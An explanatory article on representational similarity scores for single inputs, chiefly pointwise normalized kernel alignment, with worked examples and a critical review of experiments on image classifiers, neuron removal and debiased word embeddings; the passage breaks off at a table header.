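# Representational similarity scores for single inputs

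## What does it mean to compare how a single input is represented?

A representational similarity score for a single input, such as an image or a word, measures how similarly two neural networks, or two versions or layers of one network, represent that input. These scores are a recent offshoot of older measures that compare networks as wholes. Neuroscientists developed some of the older measures to compare brains with each other and with computer models. Machine learning researchers use them to ask, for example, whether two separately trained networks end up organizing the same data in the same way. Almost all of the older measures return one number for an entire collection of inputs. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) object in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* that a single number obscures which inputs the networks represent similarly. Scores for single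 inputs are meant to recover that detail.

### From activations to tables of similarity

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, for a given input. The list of activations that a layer produces for one input is the input's *representation* at that layer. If the layer has 512 units, the representation is a list of 512 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain regions the same way. Each neuron is a dimension, each pattern of activity is a point, and the arrangement of the points characterizes the representation.

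Running N inputs through the network and stacking their representations gives a matrix X with N rows and d columns, where d is the number of units. Row i corresponds to input i, and column j to unit j. Most measures then *center* the matrix by subtracting each column's average over the N inputs from every entry in that column.

To see why centering matters, suppose a layer has two units and represents four inputs as (5, 3), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2). The column averages are 3 and 3, so the centered representations are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Before centering, the dot product of inputs 1 and 2 (multiply the matching coordinates and add) is 5 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 14, which makes them look alike. After centering, it is −4. The dot product was 14 because both units are active for every input, which tells us little about these two.

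The *Gram matrix* K is the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs, or in matrix notation K = XXᵀ. For the four-input example, after centering, it looks like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Row i of this table, input i's *similarity profile*, lists that input's similarity to every input in the set, including itself. The table is N × N regardless of how many units the layer has, so layers of different widths produce tables of the same shape.

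Neuroscientists more often work with a table of dissimilarities. A common entry is the squared distance between two points, which in the example is 16 for inputs 1 and 2, 5 for inputs 1 and 3, and 4 for inputs 3 and 4. Another is one minus the correlation between two activity patterns, which ignores how active the region is overall. The squared distances can be computed from the Gram matrix as Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

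### One number for a whole set

Now take two representation spaces, X and Y, for the same N inputs, center both, and call their Gram matrices K and L. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the spaces by centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long list of N² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

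CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the two tables are the same up to a constant factor. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y, so comparing how inputs relate to one another also compares units.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from dissimilarities. One records the activity patterns, computes a table of dissimilarities for each space, and correlates the two tables:

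RSA(X, Y) = corr( v(Dˣ), v(Dʸ) )

Here v lists the N(N − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal (six in the four-input example). The correlation may be an ordinary (Pearson) correlation or a rank correlation, which depends only on how each table orders the pairs.

Separate research communities developed CKA and RSA, which give different numbers in their usual forms. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that RSA gives exactly the value of linear CKA if the tables of squared distances are centered and compared by cosine. Without the centering, RSA by cosine tends to give higher values. In one example with three points in a plane, CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value it can take for three points in a plane.

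Both measures pool over pairs of inputs, so one badly matched input can go unnoticed. In a set of 10,000 inputs, a single input is involved in 19,999 of the 100 million entries of the Gram matrix, or about 0.02 percent. Its relations to all the other inputs could differ completely between the two spaces and CKA would barely change, unless its activations were unusually large.

### Why coordinates do not carry over between models

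We can't compare an input's representations in two models simply by computing the cosine between the two vectors. The cosine is undefined when the layers have different numbers of units. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pointwise Representational Similarity* that the method also fails, less visibly, when the numbers match.

Suppose a second model's representations are those of the four-input example after a quarter turn. The centered points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) become (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The turn loses no information, but the cosine between each input's old and new coordinates is zero, which would suggest that the models have nothing in common. A network's next layer multiplies the representations X by a matrix of weights W. If Q is the matrix that performs the turn, the new representations are XQ, and a next layer with weights QᵀW produces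 XQQᵀW = XW, so every output is the same as in the original network. The Gram matrix is also the same, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so every entry in the table above applies to both models.

Such differences are to be expected in practice, because nothing pushes two networks trained from different random weights to put the same feature in the same unit. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that there is no natural correspondence between the units of different networks. Neuroscientists had met the same problem earlier. According to the abstract of *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), a central difficulty is matching the units of a computational model with the channels of a brain recording, such as single cells or the small volumes that a scanner resolves. Comparing tables avoids this matching because the rows and columns of each table stand for inputs, which are the same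 for both systems.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations, reflections and reorderings of the units (together, the orthogonal transformations), as well as uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive constant. They argue against ignoring all invertible linear maps, which can stretch one direction and shrink another, even though the next layer could undo these just as easily. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives every full-rank representation the same score, so it cannot distinguish between them. Second, networks with different starting weights develop similar dominant directions of variation, so the relative size of directions seems to be part of what the networks have learned.

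Whether to ignore a rotation depends on which differences we judge to matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, mentions word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations matters because the axes no longer have their original meanings.

When the axes are arbitrary, as they usually are, one can compare an input's relations to other inputs instead of its coordinates. One first describes, within each space separately, how the input relates to a shared *reference set* of inputs, and then compares the two descriptions. The similarity profile is one such description. Kolling and colleagues propose pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA), a score equal to the cosine between an input's similarity profiles in the two spaces.

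An alternative is to align the spaces first, by finding the rotation that brings one set of representations as close as possible to the other, and then compare coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues describe a score of this type, used in linguistics to track how the representation of a word changes over time, and Saha and colleagues extend the idea to many networks at once. This approach still needs a reference set, because someone has to choose the inputs on which to fit the rotation. The other inputs therefore enter at the fitting stage rather than in the final comparison.

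### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question of how similarly a model represents an input is incomplete unless we specify what we are comparing the representation to. At least four different comparisons are possible.

One can compare how two models represent the same input. Kolling and colleagues do this with pairs of image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights, and score each test image separately. The same method can be applied to brains. MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* describes work from 2008 in which researchers took each image's 91 dissimilarities to the other images, once from human and once from monkey inferior temporal cortex (a region involved in recognizing objects). The correlation between the two lists measured how consistently the two species represented that image.

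One can also compare the same input in one model before and after a change, such as further training or an edit meant to remove a bias. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) does this for a whole set of 1,854 object images. It correlates each network's dissimilarity table before and after fitting the network's features to odd-one-out judgments (choosing the image that belongs least with the others). This gives one number per network for how much the fit changed its representations. Correlating the tables row by row would instead give one number per image. Each unit can be matched to itself before and after the change, so comparing coordinates directly is more workable than it is between unrelated networks, although further training may still rotate the space.

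A third option is to compare the same input in two layers of one model. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for 24 similarity measures, compares layers over whole sets of inputs to test whether a measure rates neighboring layers as more similar than distant ones, as a sensible measure should. For a single input, the comparison would show at what depth its relations to other inputs change most. Kolling and colleagues suggest using PNKA for this but leave it to future work.

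The remaining comparison is between a new input and earlier inputs within one model. Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 inputs, finds no failures and releases it. To apply the test results to a new input, the company needs to know whether the model handles it the way it handled the inputs it passed on. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation as an inference from performance on a test to behavior in conditions the test did not include. One requirement it sets for that inference is that the model's robustness extend beyond the specific items in the test.

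The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this question with a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In all the known cases, a diamond appears on camera because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. It may do so for the normal reason, or because it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC distinguishes this from whether the input looks unusual, since a model may handle a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) state the problem formally in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. A defender has a trained model and a trusted set of samples on which the model is known to behave normally, and must decide whether the model's output on a new input comes from the same mechanisms as its outputs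 on the trusted set.

| Comparison | Inputs under comparison | Representation spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | One input with itself | Two |
| One model before and after a change | One input with itself | Two |
| Two layers of one model | One input with itself | Two |
| A new input against earlier inputs | Different inputs | One |

Per-input similarity scores measure the comparisons in the top three rows, but a person relying on test results wants to know about the bottom row, which the scores do not measure.

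In the four-input example, suppose the two models are the original and its quarter-turned copy. Every input has the same similarity profile in both, so any score that compares profiles gives all four inputs its highest value. But inputs 1 and 2 lie at opposite ends of the space. If the original model's *readout*, the later part that turns a representation into an output, depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, it would give these two inputs opposite answers. Suppose a tester has checked input 1 and then learns that input 2 also has a perfect score. The score shows that the two models place input 2 similarly relative to the other inputs, but it gives the tester no reason to think that the test of input 1 covers input 2.

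## How does pointwise normalized kernel alignment score an input?

Kolling and colleagues introduced PNKA in 2023 as a general tool for examining networks one input at a time. It scores an input by the cosine between the input's similarity profiles in two spaces. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the same paper, presents PNKA mainly as a way to check how methods for removing bias affect the representations of individual people.

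### The calculation

Let Y and Z hold the representations of the same N reference inputs in two spaces, with one row per input. Scoring input i takes three steps:

1. Center both matrices.
2. Compute the two Gram matrices, K = YYᵀ and L = ZZᵀ.
3. Take row i of each Gram matrix and compute the cosine of the angle between the two rows:

PNKA(i) = Kᵢ · Lᵢ / ( ‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖ )

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the input's similarity profiles in the two spaces. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖Kᵢ‖ is the length of Kᵢ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when one profile is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when one is a negative multiple of the other.

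Kolling and colleagues give two reasons for using the cosine. It puts every input's score on the same scale, and it compares relative rather than absolute similarities. Doubling all of one network's dot products, for example, leaves the proportions between them the same, so no input's score changes. Because the representations are centered, the cosine also equals the Pearson correlation between the two profiles. A Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each profile's average, and here that average is already zero. The entries of row i are the dot products of input i's centered representation with all the centered representations, which sum to zero, so the entries do too.

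PNKA can identify the inputs that two networks represent differently, even when CKA, the similarity score for the whole set, is close to 1. Suppose a layer has a single unit, with activation +1 for 5,000 inputs and −1 for another 5,000. A second network has the same activations, except that the sign is flipped for one input from each group. CKA between the two is 0.9992. PNKA is 0.9996 for each of the 9,998 inputs with unchanged activations and −0.9996 for the two with flipped signs.

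Kolling and colleagues motivate PNKA with the idea that an input is represented similarly in two spaces if the inputs closest to it in one are also the closest in the other. However, every reference input j, not only the closest ones, contributes a term KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ to the numerator, and the largest terms come from inputs whose dot products with i are large, whether positive or negative. A reference input that points in the opposite direction from i in both spaces can therefore contribute as much as a near neighbor. In their experiments, inputs with higher PNKA do tend to have more of the same nearest neighbors in both spaces, but this does not follow from the definition.

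### Rotations and uniform scaling do not change the score

Kornblith and colleagues argued that rotating or uniformly scaling a representation should not change its similarity score, and Kolling and colleagues prove that neither changes PNKA. Any rotation or reflection Q leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, as the quarter turn did earlier, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Every similarity profile therefore stays the same, even if the two spaces are rotated differently.

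Uniform scaling multiplies every representation in Y by a nonzero number α. Each entry of K is a sum of products of two activations, so K becomes α²K. The factor α² appears once in the numerator of PNKA and once in the denominator, inside ‖Kᵢ‖, so it cancels. Centering also makes PNKA invariant to shifting all the representations in a space by the same amount, because subtracting the averages removes the shift.

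### A four-input example

The earlier quarter-turned copy gave every input a perfect score, so it shows little about how the score falls when two spaces differ. An example where they do differ has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and a layer with two units. The first unit separates a and b from c and d, and has the same activations in both spaces. The second unit has smaller activations, and its values for c and d are swapped between the spaces.

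| Input | In space Y | In space Z | Profile in Y | Profile in Z | PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5, 3, −3, −5 | 5, 3, −5, −3 | 0.941 |
| b | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 3, 5, −5, −3 | 3, 5, −3, −5 | 0.941 |
| c | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | −3, −5, 5, 3 | −5, −3, 5, 3 | 0.941 |
| d | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | −5, −3, 3, 5 | −3, −5, 3, 5 | 0.941 |

Each column of activations already has a mean of zero, so it needs no centering. For input a, the numerator is 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 64. Both profiles have squared length 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68, so the denominator is 68 and the score is 64/68, or 0.941. The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order and give the same score.

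The second unit's activations are 1, −1, 1, −1 in Y and 1, −1, −1, 1 in Z. Half of the layer's features are therefore uncorrelated between the two spaces, yet every input still scores 0.941. The spaces are interchangeable if the later part of the network uses only the first unit, but if it uses the sign of the second unit, it groups a with c in Y and with d in Z.

Inputs a and b score no better than c and d, even though a and b have the same coordinates in both spaces. To see why, suppose we flip the sign of the second unit throughout Z. This is a reflection, so it leaves every score unchanged, but now c and d have the same coordinates in both spaces and a and b don't. There is therefore no fact about which pair moved. Only the position of the pairs relative to each other changed, and all four inputs share equally in that change.

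### Directions with high variance dominate

Why does a completely scrambled feature cost so little? Rewriting the formula in terms of units makes this clear. Let y and z be the centered representations of the input in the two spaces, written as columns. The input's profile in Y is the list of dot products between y and every row of Y, which in matrix notation is Yy. Its profile in Z is Zz. The numerator of PNKA is therefore (Yy)ᵀ(Zz) = yᵀYᵀZz, and the squared lengths of the profiles are yᵀYᵀYy and zᵀZᵀZz. Putting these together gives

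PNKA = yᵀ(YᵀZ)z / √( yᵀ(YᵀY)y · zᵀ(ZᵀZ)z )

The matrix YᵀY is, up to a factor of N, the covariance matrix of the units in Y: it records how much each unit varies over the reference set and which units vary together. ZᵀZ does the same for Z, and YᵀZ records how the units of one space vary with the units of the other. The factors of N cancel. So, apart from setting the averages used for centering, the reference inputs affect the score only through these three tables. (This form depends on using dot products as the measure of similarity. Kolling and colleagues mention that other similarity functions would also work, but leave them to future research.)

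In the four-input example, YᵀY and ZᵀZ both have 16 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. YᵀZ has 16 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, because the second units are uncorrelated. For input a, the numerator is 2 × 16 × 2 = 64, and the denominator is 16 × 2² + 4 × 1² = 68, as before.

For a real layer, one can always rotate the space so that its axes are the principal components. These are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the reference inputs vary along them. If λₖ is the sum of squares of the reference inputs along direction k, and yₖ is the input's own coordinate in that direction, then

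‖Kᵢ‖² = Σₖ λₖ yₖ²

An input's coordinate along a direction counts in proportion to the variance of the reference set along that direction. A typical input also has a larger coordinate where the variance is larger, since the average of yₖ² over the reference set is λₖ/N. On average, a direction therefore contributes to the squared length of a profile in proportion to λₖ², so a direction with four times the variance of another contributes sixteen times as much. In the example, the second unit accounts for 20 percent of the total variance but only 4/68, about 6 percent, of the squared length.

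The score depends steeply on the size of the second unit's activations. If that size is t instead of 1, every input scores 16/(16 + t⁴). The second feature is equally scrambled whether t is 0.5, 1 or 2, but the score falls from 0.996 to 0.941 to 0.5. The two units have equal variance when t is 2.

PNKA shares this emphasis with CKA. Kornblith and colleagues write CKA as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each space, with each pair weighted by the product of its two variances. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) replace a single principal component of a dataset with random noise of the same variance. They show that CKA between the original and altered data is approximately the sum of the squared variances of the untouched components, divided by the same sum over all components. This approximation closely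 matched the results on five sets of recordings from monkey brains. A related measure, normalized Bures similarity, falls in proportion to the replaced component's variance rather than its square. On the four-input example, it gives 16/20, or 0.8, whereas CKA gives 0.941.

Two datasets can have a high similarity score even when one lacks some of the information in the other. In the same study, Cloos and colleagues started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to maximize their similarity to a set of brain recordings. In one set of recordings, monkeys viewed colored moving dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. Even when CKA was close to its maximum of 1, a decoder identified which of the two the monkey was attending to less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings. This result concerns CKA over a whole dataset, but the reason for it also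 applies to PNKA, because both depend on the same covariances.

There are reasons to emphasize high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues regard the relative size of directions as part of what a network has learned, and low-variance directions may contain mostly noise. But the emphasis affects how one should read a score. Kornblith and colleagues compared two classifiers trained to sort photographs into ten classes. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Kolling and colleagues use the corresponding layer in their experiments. If their networks are similar in this respect, PNKA there mostly reflects where an image lies relative to the classes, and would change very little if the networks represented finer details differently.

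### How the scores combine into CKA

The numerator of CKA is a sum of products of matching entries from the two Gram matrices, and one is free to add up these products one row at a time:

CKA = Σᵢ Kᵢ · Lᵢ / ( ‖K‖ ‖L‖ )

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of K. By the definition of PNKA, Kᵢ · Lᵢ equals PNKA(i) multiplied by the lengths of the two profiles. Substituting this gives an exact relation:

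CKA = Σᵢ wᵢ PNKA(i), where wᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖ / ( ‖K‖ ‖L‖ )

The weights add up to at most 1. The squared row lengths of K add up to ‖K‖² and those of L to ‖L‖², so the sum of the weights is the cosine between the two lists of row lengths. It equals 1 only when the row lengths in one space are proportional to those in the other.

CKA therefore differs from a plain average of the PNKA scores in two ways. First, it gives more weight to inputs with long profiles. With the covariances held fixed, a profile's length along a given direction is proportional to the input's distance from the mean, so an input twice as far out as another in the same direction, in both spaces, has four times the weight. Second, CKA falls when the relative lengths of the profiles differ between the two spaces, because the weights then add up to less than 1. PNKA scores don't reflect this difference because PNKA divides by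 the lengths.

The second difference can be large. The first set of points from the previous section was (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the last two move out to (0, 2) and (0, −2) in a second space, the third input's profile changes from (0, 0, 1, −1) to (0, 0, 4, −4), which is four times as long but points the same way. The fourth input's profile also becomes four times as long, and the first two do not change. Every input has a PNKA of 1 between the two spaces, yet CKA is 80/√(68 × 128), or 0.857. So spaces that differ only by rotation and uniform scaling always yield perfect scores, but perfect scores for every input do not guarantee that the spaces have the same shape. The example relies on two groups of inputs whose dot products with each other are exactly zero, which is unlikely in a trained network, but a weaker version of the effect does not need exact zeros.

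In practice, the plain average stays close to CKA. Kolling and colleagues computed both for their pairs of image classifiers, using three network designs and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). The results below are averages over three pairs of each kind.

| Photographs | Network | CKA | Mean PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
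| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.658 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inception-v3 | 0.798 | 0.792 |

The average differs from CKA by at most 0.010 and is sometimes higher, sometimes lower. Kolling and colleagues describe PNKA as a local decomposition of global similarity measures. This is correct for CKA if the weights are used. Without them, the average only approximates CKA, and the match is good when the networks' profiles have similar lengths or when those lengths are largely unrelated to the scores.

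### Scoring a new input

The images scored in these experiments belong to the reference set, but the covariance form also makes it easy to score an input outside it. One first computes and stores the reference set's column averages and the three tables YᵀY, ZᵀZ and YᵀZ. One then runs the new input through both networks, subtracts the stored averages from its two representations, and puts the results into the formula as y and z. For two layers of 512 units, the three tables hold fewer than 800,000 numbers in total, however many reference inputs there are, while the two Gram matrices for 10,000 inputs would hold 200 million.

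Keeping the averages and tables fixed prevents a new input's score from depending on which other inputs arrive with it. Members of the reference set are scored slightly differently from new inputs, because a member's profile includes its similarity to itself, which always adds a positive term to the numerator. For input a in the example, this term is 25 of the total of 64. With thousands of inputs, it is usually negligible.

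A new input can score very differently from the reference inputs even when its coordinates are the same in both spaces. Suppose the reference set is a, b, c and d, and a new input lies at (1, 2) in both spaces. Its score is 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5, because it depends more than the reference inputs do on the unit whose meaning has changed. An input at (0, 1) in both spaces scores 0, and so does one at (0, 1) in Y and (0, −1) in Z.

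Directions along which the reference inputs do not vary have no effect on the score. For example, each space could have a third unit that is zero for all four reference inputs. A new input could then match a on the first two units but have a value of 100 on the third unit in Y and −100 in Z. It would still score 0.941, the same as a, because the third unit's entries in all three tables are zero. A good score therefore doesn't show that the two spaces agree on features that do not vary across the reference inputs.

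PNKA is undefined for an input whose representation equals the mean in either space. Its centered representation is zero, so its dot product with every reference input is zero, its profile has zero length, and the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens if the input differs from the mean only along directions in which the reference inputs do not vary. Software that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid an error will return 0 in these cases, which can be mistaken for disagreement between the two networks.

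Exact zeros are rare in layers with hundreds of units, but inputs close to the mean cause a related problem. With a fixed reference set, multiplying y by any positive number leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends on the input's direction from the mean but not its distance. In the example, an input at (0.01, 0) in both spaces scores 1. Moving it to (−0.01, 0) in Z changes the score to −1, although the shift is only 0.02 and the two groups of reference inputs are 4 apart. This barely affects CKA, because an input with a very short profile has a weight close to zero. A single input's score isn't weighted this way when reported alone, so it makes sense to report the lengths of the two profiles with it.

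## What have experiments with pointwise kernel alignment found?

In 2023, Kolling and colleagues first tried PNKA on their pairs of image classifiers, which differed only in their random starting weights, so one would expect them to be very similar. Each of the six ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 labeled about 95 percent of the photographs correctly. For each pair, the researchers computed a PNKA score for each of the 10,000 test images at the penultimate layer. This layer has 512 activations, which the last layer turns into class scores.

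### Images with low scores

Most images scored high, in line with the average CKA of 0.925 for these pairs. But an average of 710 images per pair scored below 0.85. The scores were also uneven for the two other network designs and for CIFAR-100.

A simplified model helps interpret a score of 0.85. It assumes that both networks place nearly every image exactly at the center of its class, that the ten classes are equally large, and that their centers are equally far apart. An image at the center of the cats in one network and the center of the dogs in the other scores −1/9. An image at the center of the cats in one network and halfway between the two centers in the other scores 0.67. If it is instead a little over a third of the way from the cats to the dogs in the second network, it scores 0.85. Both networks would still label this last image a cat if they chose the nearest center, so an image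 can have a low score even when both networks give it the same label.

Kolling and colleagues found the link between higher PNKA and shared nearest neighbors in all three designs and for neighborhoods of various sizes up to a fifth of the test set. The cosine between an image's coordinates in the two networks showed no such link, as expected when the axes are arbitrary. A fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set is 2,000 images, twice as many as in each class, so the overlap for the largest neighborhoods probably reflects class membership more than finer detail.

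Kolling and colleagues found that images tended to score lower when the six networks did not all give them the same label. Images that all six networks classified correctly also tended to score higher than images that at least one network got wrong. These two results overlap, because two networks that give an image different labels can't both be right.

Kolling and colleagues conclude that the networks disagree on most of the low-scoring images. Their charts don't quite establish this, because the bars for each group are scaled to add up to 100 percent, which hides how much the groups differ in size. Suppose the networks agree on 9,000 images and disagree on 1,000, and that 4 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second score below 0.85. An image on which they disagree is almost nine times as likely to score low, but such images make up only 350 of the 710 low-scoring images.

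A low score is also an unreliable sign that a particular network misclassified an image. The least accurate of the six networks got 537 test images wrong, so it must have classified at least 173 of the 710 low-scoring images correctly. PNKA also tends to miss mistakes that two networks share, because an image that both place with the same wrong class can score close to 1.

Similarity scores at the penultimate layer are likely to be linked to labels, because the network computes its class scores as weighted sums of that layer's activations, and images differ there mainly by class. An image with different neighbors in the two networks will often lie near different classes, which nearly amounts to having different labels. Kolling and colleagues list as limitations that they studied only this layer and tried few model variations. It would be more informative if scores at an early layer, long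 before the network computes class scores, predicted disagreement.

PNKA also seems unnecessary for finding disagreements, because anyone who can compute it for two classifiers has both networks and could compare their labels. To help find errors, PNKA would have to provide information beyond the labels and each network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen class. Kolling and colleagues mention earlier research that uses a model's outputs to identify likely errors, but their 2023 paper does not compare PNKA with confidence. One could compare them by counting the errors among the 710 images with the lowest PNKA and among the 710 with the lowest confidence.

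### Blurred, warped and adversarial images

Kolling and colleagues hypothesized that two similar networks agree on images that are likely under their training data and represent unusual ones differently. To test this, they altered a tenth of the test images and computed PNKA on the whole set.

The experiments used three kinds of alteration. Blurring mixed each pixel with those in a 9-by-9 square around it. Elastic distortion warped the image as if it were printed on unevenly stretched rubber. Adversarial attacks made small changes to the pixels, chosen to make a network mislabel the image. In each case, the altered images tended to score lower than the untouched ones. The pattern also appeared with other proportions of altered images, with the other network designs and on CIFAR-100.

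The adversarial result is the hardest to interpret. Kolling and colleagues altered the images to fool one network in each pair, and the attack was strong enough to bring that network's accuracy on them close to zero. The other network may still have classified many of them correctly. If so, the attack moved these images to a different class in only one network, which would lower PNKA regardless of how unusual the images were.

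Blurring and warping affect both networks without targeting either, so they are better evidence for the hypothesis. But they also make images harder to classify, and the experiment does not show whether images score low because they are unusual or because they are difficult. Some unaltered photographs also score low, even though they come from the same collection as the training images. A fairer test would compare altered and unaltered images that the networks classify equally well.

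Out-of-distribution scores are the obvious alternative for detecting unusual inputs, and they need only one network. The 2023 paper does not compare PNKA with them either.

### Removing one neuron at a time

PNKA can also compare a layer with a copy of itself that lacks one neuron. The more an image's relations to the other images change when the neuron is removed, the lower its score. Kolling and colleagues did this for each of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and listed the 100 images with the lowest scores for each neuron. Most of these images typically came from one or two classes. For 278 of the neurons, more than half of the list came from a single class, whereas a random list would contain about ten images from each class.

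The formula shows which images end up on these lists. Every entry of the Gram matrix is a sum over neurons, so removing neuron k changes image i's profile from Kᵢ to

K′ᵢ = Kᵢ − aᵢₖaₖ

where aₖ lists the neuron's centered activations for all the images, and aᵢₖ is its centered activation for image i. If the neuron's activation for an image is exactly average, aᵢₖ is zero, the profile does not change, and the image scores 1. The images that change most tend to be those for which the neuron is unusually active or inactive, relative to the length of their profile. In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, removing the second unit from space Y changes a's profile from (5, 3, −3, −5) to (4, 4, −4, −4), which gives a score of 0.970.

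One difference between PNKA and looking at activations is that a neuron can be very active for an image and still have little effect on its PNKA score. This happens if the rest of the layer already relates that image to the others in the same way. If aₖ points in the same direction as the image's profile, subtracting it shortens the profile without turning it, so the score stays at 1. This fits Kolling and colleagues' claim that the method reveals what is unique to a neuron.

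To check that the neurons carry information about particular classes, Kolling and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers based on weighted sums of activations. For each class, they trained a probe on only the 50 neurons whose lists contained the largest share of images from that class. They also trained probes on 50 random neurons and on the 50 neurons with the smallest share. For further comparison, they ranked neurons by a more established method, based on the images that activate each neuron most. The table gives the percentage of images in each class that the probes labeled correctly.

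| Class | 50 random neurons | 50 most aligned neurons (PNKA) | 50 most aligned neurons (activation) | 50 least aligned neurons (PNKA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.3 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 59.6 |
| Automobile | 95.9 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 42.3 |
| Bird | 87.8 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 1.8 |
| Cat | 76.7 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Deer | 96.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Dog | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.8 | 26.3 |
| Frog | 94.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
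| Horse | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| Ship | 96.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Truck | 96.5 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 17.6 |

Kolling and colleagues also report a second set of results for random neurons, including 82.2 percent for cats, so the baseline is somewhat uncertain. The most aligned neurons do better on every class than the random neurons in either set.

These high percentages can mislead because accuracy on one class doesn't include mistakes on the others. A probe using 50 random neurons labeled 93 percent of all the images correctly, while probes using the 50 neurons most aligned with a class labeled between 61 and 87 percent correctly. The probe for horses recognized 99.6 percent of the horses but only 1.1 percent of the deer and 0.6 percent of the frogs, which is close to what a probe would score if it labeled most animals as horses.

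The neurons least aligned with cats provide stronger evidence that many neurons in this layer specialize in particular classes. The probe trained on the 50 least aligned neurons misclassified every cat but correctly labeled between 88.6 and 98.7 percent of each of the other nine classes. Those neurons evidently carry enough information to tell the other classes apart, but very little that identifies a cat.

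Ranking neurons by activation worked about as well. Averaged over the ten classes, the probes on the most aligned neurons reached 99.1 percent on their own class with either ranking. This is unsurprising, since in the formula above an image's change depends directly on the neuron's activation for it. Kolling and colleagues point out that PNKA has more general uses, but looking at activations is a simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to, and these probes don't show that PNKA reveals anything that activations don't.

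### Debiased word embeddings

In the remaining 2023 experiment, Kolling and colleagues compared GloVe, a widely used word embedding, with three debiased versions meant to remove gender stereotypes. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from how people use words in text, and it often picks up stereotypes, such as an association between "nurse" and women. GN-GloVe is meant to confine gender information to reserved positions in the list. GP-GloVe is meant to remove stereotypes while keeping the gender information that belongs to a word's meaning. GP-GN-GloVe applies the second method to the output of the first.

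The developers of these methods had evaluated them on SemBias, a set of questions with four word pairs each. One pair differs in gender by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one reflects a stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and the other two have nothing to do with gender ("dog" and "cat"). The test subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair and selects the pair whose difference is closest in direction to the difference from "she" to "he". In a well-debiased embedding, this should be the pair that differs by definition. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the test selected each type of pair.

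| Embedding | Definition | Stereotype | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
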